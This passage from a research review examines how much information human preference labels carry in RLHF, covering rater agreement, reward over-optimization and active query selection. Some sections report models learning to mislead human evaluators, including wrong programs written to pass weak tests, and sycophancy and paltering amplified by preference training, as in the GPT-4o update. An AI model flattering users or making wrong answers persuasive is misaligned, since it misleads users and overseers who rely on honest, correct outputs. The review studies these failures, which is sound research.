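where A is the observed agreement and A₀ the agreement expected by chance. If both answers are equally popular, A₀ is one half, so 73% agreement gives a κ of 0.46. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators agreed 75.8% of the time on whether an AI agent's response left out something it should have included, but κ was only 0.12. They marked just 16.5% of responses this way, and two people who marked that share at random would already agree 72% of the time.

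Filtering annotations can raise κ a great deal. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in early annotations to 0.706 after reviews and filtering that removed about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues collected three to five annotations per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar choices would turn pure noise into perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale that Wang and colleagues used, but they acknowledge that filtering contributes to their high κ.

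### From agreement to bits

Suppose one of two answers is the one people want, with even odds, and two raters each pick it with probability a. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = a² + (1 − a)², so a = ½ · (1 + √(2A − 1)).

An agreement rate of 73% implies that each rater is right 84% of the time, so a label carries 1 − h(0.84) = 0.36 bits. The table applies the same calculation to several datasets, treating each rate as agreement on a choice between two answers.

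| Labels | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, training raters | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 63% | 75.5% | 0.20 |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | 70% | 82% | 0.31 |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | 86% | 92% | 0.61 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasiveness | 56% | 67% | 0.09 |

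The calculation assumes that both raters are equally accurate, which is doubtful for Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be right only 63% of the time, and each of their labels would carry 0.05 bits instead of 0.20.

It also assumes that every pair is equally hard. If some pairs are harder than others and the learner knows how reliable the labels are on each, the average information is higher, though never above 2A − 1. At 73% agreement, the average is between 0.36 and 0.46 bits. It reaches 0.46 when raters are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest.

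*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that single raters agreed with researchers on 72% of pairs, and that taking the majority of three raters increased agreement to 77%. These figures allow a rough check on whether people's errors are independent. If they are, and raters and researchers are equally accurate, 72% agreement implies that each is right 83% of the time. The majority of three raters would then be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs, close to the reported 77%. But the figures would also match if raters and researchers shared a bias and erred independently around it. The check supports the idea that people vary randomly around a common judgment, but it doesn't show that this judgment is what anyone wants on reflection.

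The same agreement rate can therefore go with very different amounts of information:

| How raters choose | Agreement | Information in a label |
|---|---|---|
| All want the same answer, and each errs 16% of the time | 73% | 0.36 bits about the answer they want |
| All want the correct answer, but pick the longer one on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest | 73% | 0 bits, if length is unrelated to correctness |
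| On each pair, 84% want one answer and 16% the other, and nobody errs | 73% | 1 bit about what that rater wants |

In the third case, a label still carries only 0.36 bits about which answer the majority wants. A developer who wants to serve the average user would judge the quality of these labels differently from one who wants to serve each user separately.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models acting as judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time, but with people only about 70% of the time. All three favored whichever answer came second, although the order was random. Some of their agreement therefore comes from this shared bias, so converting the 80% agreement into 0.49 bits would overstate how much information their labels convey.

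### Why raters disagree

To find out how much disagreement comes from error, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several annotations per pair. Their unfiltered κ values are low, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers looked for pairs where annotators favored different answers, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences, and found them in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes, often finding more than one per pair:

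| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences instead of mistakes, but their table supports a weaker claim because they inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers being compared. A difference in length between two answers doesn't show that either rater has a settled view about length, since someone who chose the long answer today might choose the short one tomorrow. The same people would have to judge similar pairs again to separate stable preferences from passing ones.

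In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) look for labels that don't reflect a real preference by checking whether annotators answer consistently. They draw on 1960s survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. The researchers suggest that raters also give an answer because the form requires one, especially on unfamiliar questions about values. When they removed the least consistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

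They take this as evidence that inconsistent answers lean in one direction, so averaging would not cancel them out. But the people they removed may also have had different views about harm, and with fewer raters per prompt, some close majorities would flip by chance. Consistent annotators can also give invalid labels. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass a retest, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values when they had actually interpreted the question differently.

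More specific questions may reduce this problem. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreeing 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When they had to combine the two into one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. By the calculation above, the helpfulness label carries about 0.29 bits, the safety label 0.25, and the combined label 0.18. This may be because people weigh helpfulness against safety differently even when they judge each one similarly.

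### Tone and length

Agreement among annotators can't reveal a bias that nearly all of them share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for such a bias by varying how confident answers sounded. They told language models to respond either cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers who hadn't seen that instruction to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves.

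| Tone of the answer | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked 300 outputs across five kinds of instruction, about 60 for each, so the difference between their rates of 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to only two or three outputs. The gap between the crowdworkers' rates and the researchers' is much larger. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, so the experiment didn't vary tone alone.

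Annotators can agree well with one another and still miss most of the errors. In an earlier part of the study, their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers similarly overlooked errors, often preferring answers with web links that didn't work.

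Overall quality ratings reflect factual errors even less. Hosking and colleagues related one group's ratings to the errors another group had marked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Scores rose with length too, until answers began to repeat themselves, but the researchers didn't vary length separately, so this doesn't show that adding words to an answer would raise its score.

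These findings come from models available in 2023. Confident errors are probably still hard to spot, but the degree of difficulty could be quite different for newer models. Raters can also share a bias while differing individually. For example, they may prefer longer answers on average but disagree about how long is too long.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Raters may also depart from the Bradley–Terry model in ways that neither agreement rates nor fitted scores reveal. Xing looked for such departures in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. A single set of scores can reproduce the votes only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of models, so Xing measured how far these sums were from zero.

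The data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of them, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. If model i won w of its n votes against model j, its estimated log-odds are

ℓ_ij = log[(w + ½)/(n − w + ½)],

where the halves keep the value finite if one model wins every vote. Xing then found the scores s that minimize

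Σ ρ_ij · (ℓ_ij − (s_i − s_j))²,

where ρ_ij is the share of votes on that pair. The remainder, c_ij = ℓ_ij − (s_i − s_j), is the cyclic part, which no set of scores can represent. Its share of the total is Σ ρ_ij c_ij² / Σ ρ_ij ℓ_ij².

In Xing's earlier example of three answers, where unequal attention reversed the ranking, the log-odds are ε, ε and 5ε. The best-fitting scores leave a remainder of size 5ε/3 on each pair, so the cyclic share of the squared log-odds is 8.33/27, or 31%, compared with 4.2% in the Arena votes.

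Chance alone produces some cyclic part, because each pair has a limited number of votes. To estimate how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores, then used them to run 2,000 simulations with the same number of votes on every pair, recomputing the share each time. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of runs. Data that followed one set of scores would have a 0.008 probability of reaching 4.2% or more. A second test, based on how well the scores predict the votes, gave a probability of 0.007.

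The departure is small, since predicting votes from the best scores instead of the observed win rates loses 0.0034 bits per comparison. Xing derives an approximation, one eighth of the weighted sum of squared remainders, that gives 0.0038 bits. Much of this loss is noise, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits per comparison remain after correcting for it.

The result also depends on how Xing treats the data. It holds when each pair must have at least 50 votes (p = 0.046) or 200 votes (p = 0.008). The p-value rises to 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side, and the effect is no longer significant when pairs with fewer votes are included. No single cycle stands out, so the evidence comes from all the cycles combined.

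Unequal attention could produce this pattern, but so could a mixed population of voters. Suppose three equally large groups each follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with equal attention and no default leanings:

| Group | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In two of the three groups, A beats B 73% of the time, and in the third it wins 12%, for an average of 53%. B beats C and C beats A by the same average. The pooled votes therefore form a cycle, although no individual's preferences do. Mixing prompts can also produce a cycle if one model is better at programming, another is better at poetry, and some pairs of models receive more programming questions than others. Xing acknowledges that pooling prompts and voters could explain the result, and that the analysis covers only the pairs selected for comparison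 on the website. To distinguish these explanations, the same people would have to compare several models' answers to the same prompts.

The estimate of 0.0013 bits measures only how badly one set of scores fits the votes. Even if the cyclic part were zero, voters might still convey their intent poorly, because one set of scores can also fit the votes of people who are all equally inattentive or share a bias.

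### Limits on information without known intent

Repeated labels can set an upper limit on the information in a choice between two answers. Suppose a rater with a fixed intent picks the first answer in a pair with probability q. Two independent choices then differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and the entropy of each choice is at least twice that. If repeated choices agree with average probability A, then

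I(U;Y | S) ≤ 1 − 2(1 − A) = 2A − 1.

A person who repeats 68% of their choices can therefore convey at most 0.36 bits per choice. The limit still holds if they remember some of their earlier answers, because memory raises A, which only loosens the limit. It fails if their wishes changed between answers, because some of their changed answers would then be accurate. For the same reason, agreement between different people gives a valid limit only if they want the same thing. The limit describes raters working under their usual pay and instructions, whereas Cao's capacity describes them at their best.

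Without further assumptions, repeated labels can't show that a rater's choices carry any information about intent, since a rater who always picks the longer answer also repeats every choice. Showing this requires some cases where the right answer is known from another source. Hosking and colleagues could detect the errors that crowdworkers missed only because they had checked the facts themselves.

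## Training hard on limited feedback

A reward model trained on flawed labels scores some answers too high, and optimization then makes those answers more common. Cao claims that once a learner has absorbed the useful signal in its labels, further optimization fits the noise and bias that remain. If so, measured approval should keep rising during training while true quality stalls or falls, and the model's mistakes should match its raters'. Several experiments show approval and quality diverging, but other explanations would also predict this divergence.

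### Optimizing against an imperfect copy

To measure any fall in true quality, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

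They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n moves the model log n − (n − 1)/n nats away from its starting point in KL divergence, or about 6 nats for 1,000 answers. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score follows

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

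The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly optimization erodes that gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. Choosing among more answers lowers the gold score, although the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

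With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. One pass over four times as many labels raised the gold score substantially, but four passes over the original labels gave the same score as one.

The curves match Cao's first prediction, but the cause was different because these labels contained no rater errors for the proxies to fit. Larger proxies also lost less to over-optimization when trained on the same 90,000 labels, so the smaller ones probably hadn't extracted all the information in the labels, although the larger ones may also have gained more from pretraining.

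Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimization produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a proxy might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

They also show that random error in the scores isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gold score of an answer then rises by

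Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

for each point of proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but never reverses it.

The experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore can't show whether a model learns its raters' mistakes.

### Later scaling experiments

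Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found it in methods like DPO. The formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

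Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of more labels on newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. This peak grew in a straight line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as many labels increase it by only 40%. (For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well.)

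Their theory explains the slow growth without any reference to the capacity of a label. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent and normally distributed. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The most it can gain is therefore

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the rewards, K is how far the policy may move from its starting point in KL divergence, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The same limit holds for perfect and noisy labels.

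Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels. This reduced the information each label gave about which answer had the higher gold score from one bit to between 0.08 and 0.33 bits, depending on how the errors were spread over pairs. The peak still grew roughly with √(log M). Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to varying a label's information, but its random errors had no shared bias for a model to learn. The researchers also selected among existing answers instead of training a policy.

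### Judging answers in three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct result in every case and paid more for correct judgments.

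They trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
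|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

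The programming results are the best evidence here that a model can learn its raters' blind spots. The trained model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. But the researchers had built this blind spot into the reward. The experiment shows that a model learns to exploit such a weakness in training, but it doesn't show that human labels would have introduced the weakness into the reward.

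The question-answering results are in more doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained saw so little of the passage that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. Because the model could hardly learn to answer correctly and nothing rewarded correct answers, it could improve only the persuasiveness of its arguments.

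Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena version with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The original reward carried almost no information about which answer was correct, and with the full passage it carried much more. This contrast fits the idea that when a reward contains little useful signal, training improves whatever else the reward favors. But the information was missing because of how the researchers set up the software, not because of a limit on human judgment. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people, so nobody knows whether the corrected model would still mislead evaluators. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short,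 and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that preference training raised satisfaction but reduced honesty. After training, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a test about marketplace products, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

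### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the example Cao uses most. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for its origin in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used a regression to find which features of an answer predicted the raters' choices. Other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though the raters also favored truthful answers.

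However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade whether each user claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

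Much of this preference involved claims that deserved agreement. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias toward flattery therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developers ask them to do.

Optimization can still turn a small bias in the feedback into a large one in the policy. When the answers in Anthropic's data differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.35. Suppose a reward model adds 0.35 points for agreement but otherwise scores an agreeing and a disagreeing answer equally, and the policy is initially equally likely to give either. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.35/β). It agrees 59% of the time at β = 1, matching the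 raters, and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. This amplification doesn't depend on the learner having used up any of the signal in the feedback.

Sycophancy can also increase without human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using another language model as the judge, and told the judge to emphasize or suppress values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge was told to emphasize these values than when it was told to suppress them. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. In a separate test of 14 models, putting a description of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points with no further training.

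### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

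The checks before release didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went by the users' response.

In this case, approval rose while quality fell, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Limited channel capacity doesn't explain this well, because adding a reward signal can't reduce the total information available about what people want. According to OpenAI, the weight given to each signal changed, and the new signal, based on thumbs ratings, sometimes favored agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that removes the thumbs ratings but keeps the other changes.

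### Which explanation fits

There are at least three rivals to the idea that training uses up the signal and then fits accidental errors in the labels. The raters may share a bias. The reward model may be too small or lack information the raters had. Or optimization may produce answers unlike those in the training data. A developer could distinguish these by showing raters the answers that training got wrong, and by collecting more labels of two kinds:

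| Explanation | Raters shown the bad answers | More labels on the original kind of answer | Labels on the new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fits accidental errors | Mostly reject them | Help | Help |
| Raters share a bias | Approve of them | Don't help | Don't help |
| The reward model is inadequate | Reject them | Help little | Help little |
| The new answers are unlike the old | Reject them | Help little | Help |

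Gao and colleagues' results fit the last two rows best, because the gold model itself gave the over-optimized answers low scores and larger proxies did better with the same labels. They calculate that collecting new labels in k rounds during reinforcement learning would raise the final gold score by b · d · log k, if a and b stay the same in every round, but they didn't test this. The GPT-4o update looks more like a shared bias, because users approved of the answers.

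Wen and colleagues' evaluators also approved wrong answers, but not necessarily because of a lasting bias. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, and the evaluators might have reached the same answers with more time. Their errors may therefore have come from limited judgment rather than from what they wanted. In the table, this version of Cao's claim has the same predicted results as a shared bias, so telling them apart requires changing how much the raters can find out.

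None of these studies measured the capacity of its raters. A direct test would give two groups of raters different amounts of time to judge answers with planted mistakes. The researchers would measure how many bits each group's labels carry about correctness, train a reward model on the same number of labels from each group, and optimize against each model with increasing strength. If limited capacity is the cause, correctness should peak later and higher with the more informative labels. If the cause is that raters like agreeable answers, extra time should make little difference.

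## Experiments that add information

Developers can try to get more information from feedback by asking better questions, helping raters see more, adding evidence that doesn't come from raters, or letting an AI model do some of the judging. Each approach has some experimental support, but most of the experiments either replaced the rater with a computer program or used a task with a known right answer.

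### Twenty questions with unreliable answers

In twenty questions, a player who halves the possibilities each time can identify one of M targets with log₂ M questions. If each answer is wrong with probability f, the player can't rule out any target, but they can track the probability of each one. They ask whether the target is in a set that holds half the total probability. They then multiply the probabilities of the targets that fit the answer by 2(1 − f) and the others by 2f, and repeat.

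Each answer supplies C = 1 − h(f) bits, so the search takes roughly (log₂ M)/C questions. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, trace the result to Burnashev and Zigangirov, who showed in 1974 that a player can find the target with probability 1 − δ in an average of

(1/C) · [log₂ M + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − f)/f)]

questions. If 30% of answers are wrong, the main term is 84 questions for 1024 targets, and the full formula gives 123 for a success rate of 90%. Gretta and Price also prove that for large M no way of choosing questions can reliably succeed with noticeably fewer than (log₂ M)/C.

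The hospital in the earlier example needed 310 labels to learn its house style with 91% reliability, because it asked 31 times about each of ten requirements. The ideal search would require asking whether the style was in a particular set of 512, which nobody could answer. A simpler plan is to keep asking about a requirement until one option is six labels ahead of the other, then move on to the next. This takes 148 labels on average and gets the whole style right 94% of the time.

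*Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (2016) likens a player who adapts each question to earlier answers to a sender who sees what the receiver got. A player with a fixed list of questions is like a sender without that feedback. Shannon proved that such feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel. Adapting the questions therefore can't raise the limit of C bits per answer, though it makes that limit easier to approach.

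The error rate also depends on the question. Someone who wants a 300-word answer can easily reject 100 or 900 words but can't choose between 299 and 301. Gretta and Price therefore search only for a target that is close enough, where the probability of a "yes" is within ε of one half. Their search again takes about (log₂ M)/C questions, where C is now the capacity of a channel with an error rate of ½ − ε. When ε is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of questions.

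### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move. At first, any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely. Asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but the owner couldn't tell the two apart. Volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, favors questions like this, and the paper proves that its ideal question is a choice between two identical behaviors.

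They choose the question Q whose answer Y carries the most information about the intent U:

I(U;Y | Q) = h(Y | Q) − E[h(Y | U, Q)].

The expected information from a question is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the intent. That remaining uncertainty is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. Suppose the owner loses one point for each meter per second away from their ideal speed and chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second then carries 0.007 bits, while a choice between 2 and 8 carries 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much. The learner can also subtract a penalty for each question, such as for the time it takes, and stop when no remaining question provides enough information to outweigh its penalty.

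Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants found the information-based questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions.

The method depends on an accurate model of how people choose. It also avoids pairs that people judge almost at random, which may include those with the most serious faults. If raters rarely notice a subtle security hole, the learner will predict a near-even split and ask about something else. Xing makes the general point that choosing which questions to ask can't make up for inattention if it doesn't change how closely raters look.

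### Choosing questions for language models

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model that wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. They added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicted the rater's choice, and asked raters to compare the two answers on which these predictions varied most. If every network predicts even odds, the variance is zero, so this method also avoids pairs that raters would judge at random. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, it favored the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

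With fewer than 20,000 labels, the trained model did as well as one trained on 200,000 with the standard offline method. This tenfold reduction comes from changing both how pairs were chosen and how often the model was updated. The offline method collected all its labels on answers from the starting model, while the new method updated the model after every 64 labels and collected the next labels on the updated model's answers. Frequent updates with randomly chosen pairs also beat offline training, though by less. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold reduction at one million labels by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

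They also used a larger model in place of human raters and turned its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. This simulated rater doesn't get tired or skip long answers, so the experiment can't show whether people would judge the selected pairs well.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that selected pairs gave no consistent advantage over random ones across several AI judges and models with up to 7 billion parameters. Selection also took about 20 times as long. They updated the model continuously in both conditions, which makes the comparison fairer. They suggest that a pretrained model's own answers already vary enough for random pairs to be informative. Selection did help one model, Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs.

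However, the experiment tested only one selection method, which picked the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The learner can already predict the answers for those pairs with fair confidence, so the result isn't evidence against methods that select pairs whose answers would be informative.

Favoring pairs with large predicted differences worked better in another study. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports equal or better results from such pairs with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. A pair with an obvious winner may add little information about what people want, yet still be a clear example for training the policy. Needing fewer labels therefore doesn't always mean getting more information from each one.

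*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes the criterion of Bıyık and colleagues practical for neural-network reward models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee on the number of labels based on the difficulty of the particular problem instead of the worst case.

### Helping raters see more

Even the best question can reveal only what the rater notices. In Xing's view, helping raters is valuable to the extent that it raises the attention multiplier on the comparisons that matter.

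Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several kinds of help with checking facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and treated verdicts from high-quality raters as correct. When 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without AI help, their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or six ratings per sentence raised accuracy only to 80.6%. Five independent raters of the same accuracy would reach about 90%, so some sentences must have been hard for many raters at once.

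An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Jain and colleagues had it judge each sentence 50 times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

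Accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI found. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence worked less well, because they tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. A rater who always copied the AI on the 280 uncertain sentences would be right only 60.5% of the time, and their labels would add no information to the AI's verdicts. Once raters became better at the task with practice, evidence alone no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdicts made them less accurate.

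On a wider range of tasks, the gains were much smaller. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined the judgments of more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks that included expert science questions, questions about long texts and spotting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, the raters' majority vote 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them couldn't have exceeded 77.8%. The AI was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to use the raters' answer instead.

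Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. When raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly.

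In the other kind of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones and people answered the parts where it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages, 18 points on very hard academic questions and 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It didn't change on the deception tasks. Xu and colleagues think this is because the AI divided those conversations by topic, which doesn't help anyone see whether a speaker is lying. The results for individual tasks are uncertain because the test set for assisted raters had only 122 questions across eight datasets.

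AI-written critiques have a similar record. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work in which CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in other models' answers, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also report that debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, has helped only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

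Neither of the two main studies gave raters more time without other help, so they don't show how much accuracy raters could gain just by slowing down.

### Evidence that doesn't come from raters

To remedy the error floor, Rodriguez Dominguez proposes adding evidence that doesn't pass through the rater, such as a program's test results. His experiments give this proposal little support.

He first trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data and tested them on 300 others. For the hybrid, he mixed each model's score with a second score, which measured how probable a small language model, TinyLlama, found the answer. This table gives the share of test pairs that each ranked correctly:

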